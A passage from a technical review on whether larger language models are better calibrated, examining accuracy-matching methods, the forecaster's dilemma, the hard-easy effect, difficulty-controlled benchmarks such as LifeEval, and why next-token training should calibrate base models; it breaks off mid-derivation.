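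To find out how many reversals might be due to chance, they drew repeated random samples of the questions and recomputed both comparisons each time. Fewer than half of the reversals (122 of 265) held in at least 95% of these samples. Some were also tiny. On TriviaQA with verbalised confidence, Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE 0.110 lower than the 8B model, and after instance alignment both had an ECE of 0.183. The unrounded difference was about 0.001 in favour of the smaller model, so this counts as a reversal, but it is better described as the disappearance of the 70B model's advantage.

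### Repeated figures in the published tables

Some of the published results appear to contain clerical errors. The matched scores for the two GPT-OSS models are identical to those from a different comparison, which matched each model with itself at low reasoning effort. Under distribution alignment, the 20B model should have kept its unmatched ECE of 0.250 because it is the less accurate of the pair, but the table lists 0.311. The two models were therefore probably never matched with each other.

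The unmatched scores allow a partial check of the GPT-OSS result. On TriviaQA, the 120B model had 78.8% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.129. If its results were reweighted to the 20B model's accuracy of 60.3%, its Brier score would be at most 0.242, a maximum it would reach only if it had given every right answer a confidence of 1.0. The 20B model's score was 0.243, so the larger model would at worst have tied on this measure. The same figures are not enough to determine which model would have the lower ECE.

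Several results for the other pairs also repeat where they should differ. With sampled confidence on GPQA and LiveBench, the scores of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models are the same before and after reweighting, which should have moved the larger models' accuracy by 13 to 21 points. With verbalised confidence on the same two datasets, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B have the same scores as each other after reweighting. The highest reversal rate, 53% for verbalised confidence under distribution alignment, is 8 of 15 comparisons and must include these two ties. On LiveBench, the unmatched P(True) scores of Llama 3.1 70B are the same as its verbalised confidence scores.

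Excluding the GPT-OSS pair and these seven comparisons leaves 17 comparisons on TriviaQA, GPQA, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro. In how many of them did the larger model have the lower ECE?

| Confidence method | Comparisons | Unmatched | Distribution-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| P(True) | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Sampled confidence | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 17 | 14 | 7 |

The larger model's usual advantage also disappeared in this smaller set, but mostly for P(True) and sampled confidence. With verbalised confidence, the advantage remained in five of six comparisons, though in two of those it was 0.012 or less.

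The larger model's calibration advantage persists most clearly for Llama 3.1 with verbalised confidence. On MMLU-Pro, the ECE was 0.573 for the 8B model and 0.285 for the 70B model. After distribution alignment, it was 0.577 and 0.402, so about 60% of the difference remained. The 70B model's ECE also remained more than 0.12 lower on GPQA and LiveBench.

*Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) reports a similar difference but does not match the models on accuracy. The smaller models were severely overconfident when they stated their confidence as a percentage, and the 70B model was not. Calibration did not change steadily with size, because most of the difference lay between the 70B model and all the smaller ones. Every model was underconfident when judging whether one sentence follows from another, and overconfident on a second task. Reweighting an underconfident model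 to a lower accuracy can reduce its ECE, so matching accuracy could lower a larger model's ECE on the first task and raise it on the second.

### Why outcome matching penalises a calibrated model

Outcome matching can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated because it selects or reweights answers by their outcomes. The following objection is derived from the definitions and does not come from Yang and colleagues.

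The perfectly calibrated large model used as an example for Murphy's formula gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.7, so its accuracy is 0.8. To match a small model with an accuracy of 0.5, distribution alignment gives each of the large model's right answers a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each wrong one a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

| Confidence | Share right before | Share right after | Share of total weight | Difference after |
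|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

After matching, the large model's ECE is 0.28, even though its confidences were exactly right before. Suppose the small model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and gets half of them right. Its ECE is 0.20 before and after matching, so it now ranks as better calibrated than the large model. The Brier ranking also reverses, because reweighting raises the large model's score from 0.15 to 0.31 while the small model's stays at 0.29.

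The general rule is that reweighting multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor at every confidence level. If a share *c* of the answers with confidence *c* was right before, the share afterwards is

$$c'=\frac{kc}{kc+1-c},\qquad k=\frac{t/(1-t)}{a/(1-a)}$$

In the example, *k* is 1/4. When the target is below the model's own accuracy, *k* is below 1, and a calibrated model becomes overconfident in every bin, except on answers with a confidence of exactly 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues generally lower the more accurate model's accuracy to match the other's, so this penalty falls on the larger model.

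The ranking can also depend on which model's accuracy is adjusted to match the other's. If the small model's accuracy in the example is adjusted up to 0.8 instead, its constant confidence of 0.7 gives it an ECE of 0.10, while the large model's ECE stays at zero. This reverses the ranking, even though the two sets of answers are the same.

Instance alignment can penalise the small model instead. Suppose the large model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and the small model gives every answer 0.5. Both are calibrated on the full test, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Keeping only these questions gives each model an accuracy of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The large model's ECE stays at zero, but the small model's rises from zero to 0.30 because its confidence is still 0.5.

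Real models do not make independent errors, and the direction of the bias changes with the overlap. Suppose the large model correctly answers every question the small one does, and more. Both models are right on 50% of the questions and both are wrong on 20%, so their accuracy on these questions is 0.71. The calibrated large model has an ECE of 0.09 on this subset. If the small model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, its ECE falls from 0.20 on the full test to 0.01 on the subset, which is lower than the large model's. Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA is close to this second case, since the 7B model was right and the larger model wrong on only about 21 of the 1,500 questions.

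Among calibrated models, more accurate ones tend to be more confident in their wrong answers. A calibrated large model that reports 0.9 for half its answers and 0.7 for the other half has an average confidence of 0.75 in its wrong answers, compared with 0.50 for a calibrated small model that always reports 0.5. On TriviaQA, the published Brier scores imply that the root-mean-square verbalised confidence of Qwen2.5 72B in its wrong answers was about 0.80, compared with at most 0.73 for the 7B model. That difference alone is not evidence that the larger model is worse at judging its answers.

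### The forecaster's dilemma

Researchers who evaluate weather and economic forecasts call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) examines what happens when people judge forecasts only after an extreme event, such as a financial crisis or an earthquake. A forecaster who always predicts disaster then looks skilful, because nobody counts the false alarms.

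Lerch and colleagues demonstrate this with three forecasters and 10,000 simulated observations. The first, an informed forecaster, predicts the mean of the distribution that produced each observation. The second always predicts zero, the long-run average. The third, whom they call the extremist, adds 2.5 to each informed forecast. The table gives the mean squared error of each forecaster.

| Forecaster | All observations | Largest 5% of observations |
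|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster on the full set, but beats a forecaster who made the best possible use of the same information when only the largest observations are counted.

The same thing happened with forecasts of the American economy from 1985 to 2011. A model with changing parameters had an average error of 0.292 when forecasting current-quarter growth, compared with 0.330 for a simpler model with fixed parameters. When Lerch and colleagues kept only the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth, the errors were 0.659 and 0.654, so the simpler model looked slightly better. When they kept only quarters with high inflation, all four models looked worse at forecasting inflation for the current quarter than for a year ahead, which makes little sense.

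Lerch and colleagues explain that the same cases can be grouped by forecast to examine the outcomes, or by outcome to examine the forecasts. Calibration is a rule about the first grouping only, and there is no corresponding rule for how confident a good forecaster should be in wrong answers. They therefore advise evaluators to use every case and group by forecast. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) likewise recommends averaging outcomes over forecasts of similar value, which a reliability diagram already does.

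Lerch and colleagues cite a result from Gneiting and Ranjan that applies directly to distribution alignment. A proper scoring rule is no longer proper if it is weighted by outcome, and the best report becomes the true probability adjusted by the weights. For right and wrong answers, this adjustment is the formula for *c*′ above. The large model in the example would get its best distribution-aligned Brier score by reporting 0.69 where the true probability is 0.9 and 0.37 where it is 0.7, which are much too low for practical use.

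The comparison with forecasting is inexact because a model's own answer determines whether the outcome is right or wrong, whereas an earthquake happens whatever the seismologist predicts. Another difference is that distribution alignment uses different weights for different models. The dilemma also weakens as events become more predictable. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the informed forecaster beat the extremist even on the largest observations when that forecaster's information left little uncertainty. Similarly, outcome matching does little harm when a model gives nearly all its right answers a confidence near 1 and nearly all its wrong ones a confidence near 0.

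### When reweighting is a fair comparison

Yang and colleagues adapt distribution alignment from survey sampling and studies of cause and effect, where researchers reweight groups that differ in age or health before comparing them. They reweight by correctness instead. The method assumes that if accuracy changed, the distribution of confidence would stay comparable within the right answers and within the wrong answers. They call this assumption conditional exchangeability.

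Reweighting assumes that if Qwen2.5 72B had been right on only 41.4% of the trivia questions, its additional mistakes would have had the same confidences as the mistakes it actually made. A model that reports lower confidence on harder questions would violate this assumption. It would make more mistakes on those questions but could stay calibrated at the lower accuracy, whereas reweighting predicts that it would become overconfident.

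If a model stays calibrated when its accuracy changes, the distribution of its confidence must change among its right answers, its wrong answers, or both, unless its confidences are always 0 or 1 and always correct. Distribution alignment therefore assumes that the larger model would not adjust properly to harder questions, but whether it does is part of what a calibration test should measure.

How well the assumption holds depends on how confidence is measured. If a model outputs a confidence of 0.9 for every question, the confidences of its right and wrong answers don't change with accuracy, so reweighting gives exactly the ECE the model would have on harder questions. Verbalised confidence is often nearly constant, as it was for o1 in the tests by Han and colleagues and for Shen's small models. For such models, distribution alignment is a reasonable way to estimate how much accuracy contributed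 to a lower ECE.

Sampled confidence is more likely to respond to difficulty, since a model that does not know an answer tends to give several different ones. The penalty that reweighting imposes on a calibrated model may therefore explain part of the reversals for sampled confidence. On MMLU-Pro, the sampled confidence of Llama 3.1 70B was close to calibrated, with an ECE of 0.050 compared with 0.068 for the 8B model. After reweighting, the ECE was 0.158 for the 70B model and 0.067 for the 8B model. Reweighting from 57.6% to 31.6% accuracy would make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident.

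Most of the larger models were less well calibrated than this, so the examples cannot show how much of a given reversal the method caused. They do suggest that a reversal under distribution alignment is weaker evidence than an advantage that survives it. Llama 3.1 70B kept much of its advantage in verbalised confidence even though reweighting worsened its score, so its real advantage at equal accuracy may be larger than the reweighted figures indicate.

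Yang and colleagues advise against relying on any single method. They recommend distribution alignment as the default, because it uses all the answers, and instance alignment as a check. In 79.2% of the 120 combinations of model pair, dataset and confidence method, the two methods agreed on whether the ranking reversed. But both select or reweight answers by outcome, so they can share the same bias, and their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent methods. Reversals are more common when accuracies differ by over 10 points, which doesn't help to separate the explanations either. A larger difference in accuracy gives the larger model more unearned advantage before matching, but it also requires more extreme weights, which increase the penalty afterwards.

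### When both models rate the same answers

Candidate alignment avoids this objection because it does not select or reweight answers by outcome. Yang and colleagues use it as a diagnostic, not a replacement for testing a model on its own answers. They also found that it often disagreed with the other two methods, and that it alone reversed the ranking in 20.8% of the 120 cases.

The table shows on how many of four datasets (TriviaQA, GPQA, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro) the larger model had the lower ECE when both models rated the same answers.

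| Pair | Verbalised confidence | P(True) | Sampled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B and 72B | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 (two ties) |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The GPT-OSS row again repeats scores from the comparisons of reasoning effort, so those two models may have rated different pools of answers. The two Qwen2.5 ties are also exact repetitions.

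For Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, the larger model's verbalised confidence was better calibrated in all eight comparisons, both before and after matching. Matching reduced the average advantage in ECE from 0.18 to 0.10. One comparison includes a repeated figure for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, but the averages without that comparison are similar, at 0.16 and 0.09. By this method, a little under half of the larger models' advantage came from the answers they were rating, and the rest remained when both models rated the same answers.

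With P(True), the larger model was ahead in five of the eight comparisons both before and after matching, but not the same five. On GPQA, matching moved the larger Qwen2.5 model from behind to ahead and the larger Llama 3.1 model from ahead to behind.

Sampled confidence gave the opposite result to verbalised confidence. The larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were ahead in five of eight comparisons when each model rated its own answers, but in none when both rated the same pool. On FreshQA, the smaller model also had the lower ECE in all three pairs. On TriviaQA, the ECE of Qwen2.5 72B rose from 0.117 on its own answers to 0.224 on the pool, while that of the 7B model fell from 0.089 to 0.078. One possible reason is that sampled confidence depends on how often a model repeats an answer. A model may therefore give low confidence to another model's correct answer if it rarely produces that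 answer itself.

Having both models rate the same answers also does not remove every effect of knowledge. Suppose half the candidate answers in a pool are right. A large model can answer 80% of the questions, and on those it correctly gives each candidate a confidence of 1 or 0. On the other 20% it gives every candidate 0.7, although only half of them are right. A small model does the same but can answer only 20% of the questions. Both models are overconfident by 0.20 on the questions they cannot answer, but the large model's ECE is 0.04 and the small model's is 0.16 because the large model has fewer such questions.

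All the models in these comparisons are post-trained, so the results do not directly apply to base models. Outcome matching could also be more misleading for base models, because their option probabilities and sampled confidences are often close to calibrated before any adjustment. The closer a model is to perfect calibration, the more of its reweighted error comes from the reweighting.

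## Comparing models on items of matched difficulty

Outcome matching can mislead because it sorts a model's answers by whether they were right. Researchers can avoid this by controlling the questions instead, in one of three ways.

| Design | What it holds fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Both models answer the same questions | Subject, wording, number of options | Accuracy |
| Each model answers its own questions, chosen so that both have the same accuracy | Accuracy | Subject, wording, how misleading the questions are |
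| Both models answer questions grouped by other people's or models' difficulty ratings | The questions, and their difficulty for the group that rated them | Accuracy within each group |

Most comparisons of model size use the same questions for both models, so the larger model's higher accuracy can lower its expected calibration error (ECE). Choosing separate questions for each model so that both are equally accurate removes that advantage. Grouping shared questions by difficulty shows whether confidence falls as questions get harder, but the larger model will usually still be right more often within each group.

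Item difficulty here means how often a stated reference group gets a question wrong. Item response theory, a framework from educational testing, estimates it together with the ability of whoever is answering. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer depends on ability θ minus difficulty *b*:

$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

Suppose a small model has an ability of 0 and a large one an ability of 2. On questions of difficulty 1, the small model gets 27% right and the large one 73%. To give both models 50% accuracy, a researcher would ask the small model questions of difficulty 0 and the large one questions of difficulty 2.

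The researcher has to choose those questions without looking at the answers that will be scored, for example by topic or by the large model's results on a separate sample of similar questions. Discarding questions the large model got right in order to lower its accuracy would be outcome matching again.

### Do people who know more judge their knowledge better?

Psychologists asked the same question about people in the 1970s. *Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1977) reports experiments in which participants chose between two answers and gave a probability from 0.5 to 1.0 that their choice was right. A review, *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), had already described these experiments.

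People's confidence was unrelated to their accuracy on two nearly impossible tasks. In one, they judged whether European or Asian children had drawn some sketches (53% right). In the other, they predicted from charts whether share prices would be up or down three weeks later (47% right). On a handwriting task, people who had studied ten labelled samples could tell European from American writers 71% of the time. They were much better calibrated than people who had studied unlabelled samples, who were right 51% of the time.

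Lichtenstein and colleagues then grouped answers to general knowledge questions by how much each person knew and how hard each question was. The most knowledgeable people were substantially underconfident on the easiest questions, and the least knowledgeable were substantially overconfident on the hardest. Across 16 experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but mean confidence ranged only from 0.65 to 0.86. Confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, so people were less confident on harder tests, but not by enough. Psychologists call overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect.

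Two further comparisons held difficulty constant. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge, and got 76% right on both. Their calibration was also the same on both, although Lichtenstein and colleagues had thought that experts might know the limits of their knowledge better in their own field. Lichtenstein and colleagues also compared graduate students with their usual volunteers, mostly undergraduates, on 73 questions each, pairing every question from one group with one that the other group had found equally hard. The graduate students were slightly better calibrated at confidences of 0.5 and 1.0, but the difference was small compared with the effect of difficulty.

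Greater knowledge therefore made little difference to calibration when accuracy was equal. More recent experiments by Yuhan Han and Dunning support this. Experts in climate science, statistics and investment were on average less overconfident than non-experts, but according to a summary by the John Templeton Foundation, the experts' larger number of right answers could explain the difference.

### A judge who always reports 0.7

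Suppose a judge answers 100 hard questions and 100 easy ones, gets 50 of the hard ones and 90 of the easy ones right, and reports a confidence of 0.7 every time. Overall accuracy is 0.7, so the ECE is zero. Within each group the ECE is 0.2, because the judge is overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones. A second judge with the same answers reports 0.5 on the hard questions and 0.9 on the easy ones. This judge's ECE is zero overall and in each group.

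The first judge's perfect score also depends on the mix of questions. With 160 hard questions and 40 easy ones, or the reverse, the ECE would be 0.12. If models of three sizes all gave every answer a confidence of 0.7, and more of the questions were easy for the larger models, the middle-sized one could look best calibrated even though all three assigned confidence in the same way.

The strength of the hard-easy effect depends on how much confidence changes with accuracy. If mean confidence rises by β points for every point of accuracy, the overconfidence gap changes by β − 1 points. The effect therefore appears whenever β is below 1 and is strongest when confidence does not change at all.

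### How much of the hard-easy effect is statistical

In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1977 data, overconfidence turned into underconfidence at about 75% accuracy. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000), Juslin, Winman and Olsson argue that ordinary statistical effects can produce this pattern in people who have no bias.

One of these effects arises because the confidence scale has limits. As with option probabilities, people cannot be underconfident when their accuracy is at chance, or overconfident when it is perfect. Random variation in reported confidence therefore pushes the averages towards the middle of the scale. If people chose numbers at random between 0.5 and 1.0, their mean confidence would be 0.75 on every test, and the switch from overconfidence to underconfidence would come at 75% accuracy.

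Using accuracy both to rank tests by difficulty and to calculate overconfidence can also create a false hard-easy effect. Suppose four tests all have a true accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.75, but luck in the choice of questions gives observed accuracies of 0.80, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.70. The overconfidence gaps, mean confidence minus observed accuracy, are then −0.05, 0.05, −0.05 and 0.05. The data show a perfect hard-easy effect even though mean confidence matched true accuracy on every test.

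The last is regression to the mean, which Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used to reconcile two lines of research. Studies that grouped judgments by the true probability had generally found underconfidence, while calibration studies, which group them by stated confidence, had usually found overconfidence. Random error in judgments can produce both patterns. Suppose half of a person's answers have a 0.6 chance of being right and half a 0.8 chance, and the person's stated confidence is 0.1 too high or too low at random. Mean confidence matches accuracy for both kinds of question, but answers given at 0.9 confidence are right only 80% of the time, answers at 0.5 are right 60% of the time, and the ECE is 0.05. These errors appear when answers are grouped by confidence but not by difficulty, the reverse of the pattern for the judge who always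 reported 0.7.

Juslin and colleagues measured how much of the effect remained after they corrected for two of these problems. They used 17 sets of questions from their own laboratory. To avoid using the same accuracy figure twice, they took accuracy from one half of each set and the overconfidence gap from the other, a method they credit to Klayman and colleagues.

| Correction | Change in overconfidence gap per unit of accuracy |
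|---|---|
| None | −0.63 |
| Ends of the scale | −0.41 |
| Using accuracy twice | −0.42 |
| Both | −0.20 |

The last figure has a 95% margin of error of 0.27, so it is compatible with no effect. Juslin and colleagues warn that each correction relies on assumptions and that errors may accumulate when corrections are combined. In their wider review of 130 samples, the overconfidence gap changed reliably with accuracy but not with mean confidence.

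In *Confidence in judgment*, Harvey (1997) disputed the argument that random error explains overconfidence. He objected that researchers who make this argument seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. He concluded that no single theory accounted for everything that influences confidence.

The same statistical problem arises with language models. If benchmarks are sorted by a model's accuracy and its overconfidence gap is plotted against that accuracy, the plot will tend to slope downward because the gap is confidence minus accuracy. Using an independent measure of difficulty avoids this.

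### LifeEval

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifeEval, a test whose difficulty is known in advance. Given a person's sex and an age they have reached, a model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the true probability for any guess. The researchers use that probability as the guess's score, so luck in whether a particular guess turns out right doesn't affect it. A question's difficulty is 1 minus the highest score any guess could get.

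The table shows seven of the 11 post-trained models tested. The last column is the change in the overconfidence gap per unit of difficulty. It is 0 if confidence falls as fast as the score when questions get harder, and about 1 if confidence does not change.

| Model | Mean score | Mean confidence | ECE | Difficulty slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.941 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.874 |
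| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.782 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.180 |

The two Llama models differ in size but come from one family, and both were tested on the same questions of known difficulty. The 70B model's score was 5 points higher, but its confidence was 12 points higher, so its ECE was worse. The slopes were similar, and neither model's confidence fell much as the questions got harder.

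The 70B model's ECE equals its overconfidence gap, but this single figure hides a large difference between easy and hard questions. The regression line implies that the model was underconfident by about 0.1 on questions with a difficulty of 0.1 and overconfident by about 0.6 on those with a difficulty of 0.9. Much like the judge who always reports 0.7, it reported similar confidence on easy and hard questions.

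The models in LifeEval also had nearly equal accuracy, without any selection of answers. The best possible mean score was 56.8%, and every model in the table except Llama 3.1 8B scored between 53.0% and 54.5%. Yet their ECE ranged from 0.025 to 0.267, a tenfold difference that accuracy cannot explain. Training to reason before answering seems to matter more. The average slope was 0.168 for the five reasoning models and 0.732 for the six others. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 have the same number of parameters, but their slopes were 0.053 and 0.782.

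This is one narrow task with one clear comparison of sizes, and it uses only verbalised confidence. Michael and colleagues also gave the models five existing sets of questions. On the hardest of the ordinary question sets, logic problems from a law school admission test, average accuracy was 58.6% and the models tended to be overconfident. On science questions and reading comprehension, which were easy for the models overall, every model was underconfident except Llama 3.1 8B. Michael and colleagues think this is probably because of its small size. A simple explanation is that questions that are easy for most models are harder for an 8B model, so the test may not have been easy for it.

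### Standard and hard tasks

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) covers more sizes. It reports the overconfidence gap of 12 models on a Standard and a Hard subset of its tasks. The table gives the results for three pairs of models from the same family.

| Pair | Standard: smaller | Standard: larger | Hard: smaller | Hard: larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B and 30B, reasoning | 0.223 | 0.165 | 0.347 | 0.336 |
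| Qwen 4B and 30B, instruction-tuned | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.629 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3B and a larger Llama | 0.370 | 0.252 | 0.534 | 0.492 |

All 12 models were more overconfident on the Hard subset. The larger model in each pair had the smaller gap on both subsets, but its advantage was much smaller on the Hard subset, falling from 0.240 to 0.063 for the instruction-tuned Qwen models. This may be because both models fail most of the hard tasks, which would shrink the larger model's accuracy advantage and therefore its calibration advantage, but the gaps alone can't confirm this.

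Both studies therefore vary model size and question difficulty, but neither gives a small and a large model different questions on which they are equally accurate. Neither makes a comparison like the one Lichtenstein and colleagues made between graduate students and undergraduates.

The prompt also affects how strongly a model's confidence responds to difficulty. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that the confidence of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B was less sensitive to difficulty than people's confidence is. When the models gave their confidence first and answered in a separate prompt, they were less overconfident and their confidence followed difficulty more closely. A comparison of model sizes could therefore give different results with different prompts.

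*Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) reports that calibration improved significantly in larger models when the prompt included wrong options alongside the right one, while smaller models estimated their uncertainty poorly. Listing the options can also make a question easier, so accuracy probably changed along with the format.

### Difficulty rated by other models

For ordinary questions, nobody can calculate difficulty from a table. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured it as the share of eight open models, with 8B to 70B parameters, that got each problem wrong. The models answered 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC. When the researchers studied one model, they left it out of the group so that its own mistakes did not affect which problems counted as hard. A comparison of two sizes would have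 to leave out both models, because otherwise the smaller one's failures would make the problems it failed count as hard.

Difficulty for models only partly matched difficulty for people, with a rank correlation of 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC. Two models compared on "hard" questions may therefore rank differently depending on whether the researchers used difficulty for people or for models.

Bao and colleagues measured several signs of uncertainty, including semantic entropy, which is closely related to sampled confidence and is high when repeated samples have many different meanings. They also rewrote each problem in seven ways and checked whether the answers agreed. In one example, Qwen3 8B solved a problem that three quarters of the models had failed. But on the seven rewritten versions, it gave the right answer only twice, the same wrong answer three times and no usable answer twice.

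The results for correctly answered problems bear directly on outcome matching. The table gives average rank correlations with difficulty for those problems alone.

| Sign of uncertainty | HARP | E2H-AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between rewritten versions | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Average uncertainty about the next token | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The models' samples agreed less on hard problems than on easy ones, even when the answer was right. This is evidence against distribution alignment's assumption that confidence in right answers does not change with accuracy, at least for sampled confidence. It also supports the suspicion that reweighting made the larger models look more overconfident than they were in the comparisons by Yang and colleagues. The assumption seems safer for uncertainty about individual tokens, which changed little with difficulty. These correlations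 are averages over models, so they do not show whether the relationship changes with model size.

One weakness of difficulty ratings is that they can contain information unavailable to the model. The judge who reported 0.7 on everything may have been unable to tell the hard questions from the easy ones. If so, 0.7 was the best possible report, and the errors of 0.2 appear only because someone else sorted the questions afterwards. LifeEval largely avoids this problem because the age and the number of years in the question show how hard it is.

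### Tests built from questions that earlier models failed

Test makers sometimes select questions that existing models have answered incorrectly. They did this for Humanity's Last Exam and for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI selected using GPT-4's mistakes. This keeps a test difficult, but the questions are chosen for the mistakes of the models used in selection and not for those of later models.

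Suppose an older and a newer model each answer the same 1,000 questions with a constant confidence of 0.8 and get 800 right. Both have an ECE of zero. A test maker then keeps only the 200 questions that the older model got wrong. The newer model also got 100 of these wrong.

| | All 1,000 questions: accuracy | All 1,000 questions: ECE | 200 selected questions: accuracy | 200 selected questions: ECE |
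|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.80 |
| Newer model | 80% | 0.00 | 50% | 0.30 |

The newer model now appears far more accurate and far better calibrated, although the two were equally good on the full set. If the test maker asked the older model the selected questions again, it would probably get a few right, because some of its mistakes were bad luck, and the difference would shrink but not disappear. If the newer model is also larger, the difference looks like an effect of size.

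Human tests show the same effect in a milder form. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 samples of questions that researchers had picked by unspecified or informal methods with 35 random samples from a defined population, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Mean confidence was 0.73 in both groups, but accuracy was 0.64 on the picked questions and 0.72 on the random ones, so people were overconfident by 0.09 and 0.01 respectively. They attribute the difference to researchers' tendency to pick surprising questions, on which normally reliable reasoning fails.

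Difficulty explained only part of the difference. When Juslin and colleagues compared samples of both kinds with an average accuracy of 0.65, the gap was still 0.10 for the picked questions and 0.05 for the random ones. Similarly, if a study equalises accuracy by giving a small and a large model different questions, and only the large model's are trick questions, the large model may look more overconfident.

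Selecting questions that a model got wrong lowers that model's accuracy on the test but does not change its confidence in a given answer. This selection could therefore explain some of the 12-point accuracy gap between o3 and o1 on Humanity's Last Exam, but not why o3's stated confidence was 38 points lower. Comparisons among models released after the test was built are fairer, unless one of them makes the same mistakes as the models used for selection.

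## Whether pretrained base models become better calibrated with size

The comparisons at matched accuracy all used post-trained models. For base models, the training objective gives a reason to expect good calibration at any size. If that reasoning holds, a larger base model will answer more questions correctly but will not be much better calibrated, because the smaller one already has little calibration error.

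### Why next-token training should correct a wrong confidence

A base model's loss on each token of its training text is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to that token. Suppose that on questions with two possible answers, a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If it gave 0.6 instead, the loss would fall to 0.673 with no change in accuracy. A weaker model that gives 0.4 to answers that are right 30% of the time could reduce its loss by almost as much by lowering that probability to 0.3.

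Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, made this argument precise for yes-or-no predictions. They consider adjustments κ that replace each predicted probability *v* with another, κ(*v*), using no other information about the case. A predictor *f* is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment lowers its expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y,f(x))\bigr]\le \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y,\kappa(f(x)))\bigr]\quad\text{for every }\kappa$$

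Here ℓ is any strictly proper scoring rule, such as the log loss. The proof has two cases. If the predictor is calibrated, the outcome occurs with frequency *v* whenever the prediction is *v*, so replacing *v* with another value raises the expected loss. If the predictor is not calibrated, replacing each *v* with the actual frequency lowers the loss.

But minimising a loss does not always produce calibration. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. In their example, half the cases have outcome 0 and input values spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the other half have outcome 1 and input values spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of outcome 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 from −1 to 1, and 1 above that. No S-shaped curve can match these jumps, and the curve with the lowest loss is badly calibrated. Predicting 0.5 for every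 case would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

A neural network needs only a few extra layers to compute any reasonably smooth adjustment of its output, so Błasiok and colleagues expect a well-trained network to have made such adjustments already. They prove this for an idealised training method that finds the lowest possible sum of loss and a penalty for complexity. The claim remains a heuristic for the methods developers actually use.

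The adjustment must also lower the loss on new data. The image classifiers of 2017 had fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so their training loss did not reflect their overconfidence on other images. Language models train on far more data, and often train on each text only once, which keeps their training loss close to their loss on new text.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) recalibrated the next-token predictions of 45 base-model checkpoints from four groups of models, including Pythia and Qwen. Loss on text held out from the recalibration fell by less than 0.34% in every case. This supports the argument at the level of single tokens, although the loss is not very sensitive to small calibration errors. For a model with a loss of 2 nats per token, a 0.34% reduction is compatible with an average gap of almost 0.06 between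 confidence and accuracy, so calibration could still change modestly with size.

### From single tokens to whole answers

For an open-ended question, the model's confidence can't be read from the probability of a single token. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument to such questions by using the total probability of all replies that share the most likely meaning. Sampled confidence is an estimate of this total.

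They then consider adjustments that depend on the confidence *c* in the favoured answer. An adjustment multiplies the probability of every reply with that meaning by the same factor, *e*^τ(*c*), and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The new confidence is

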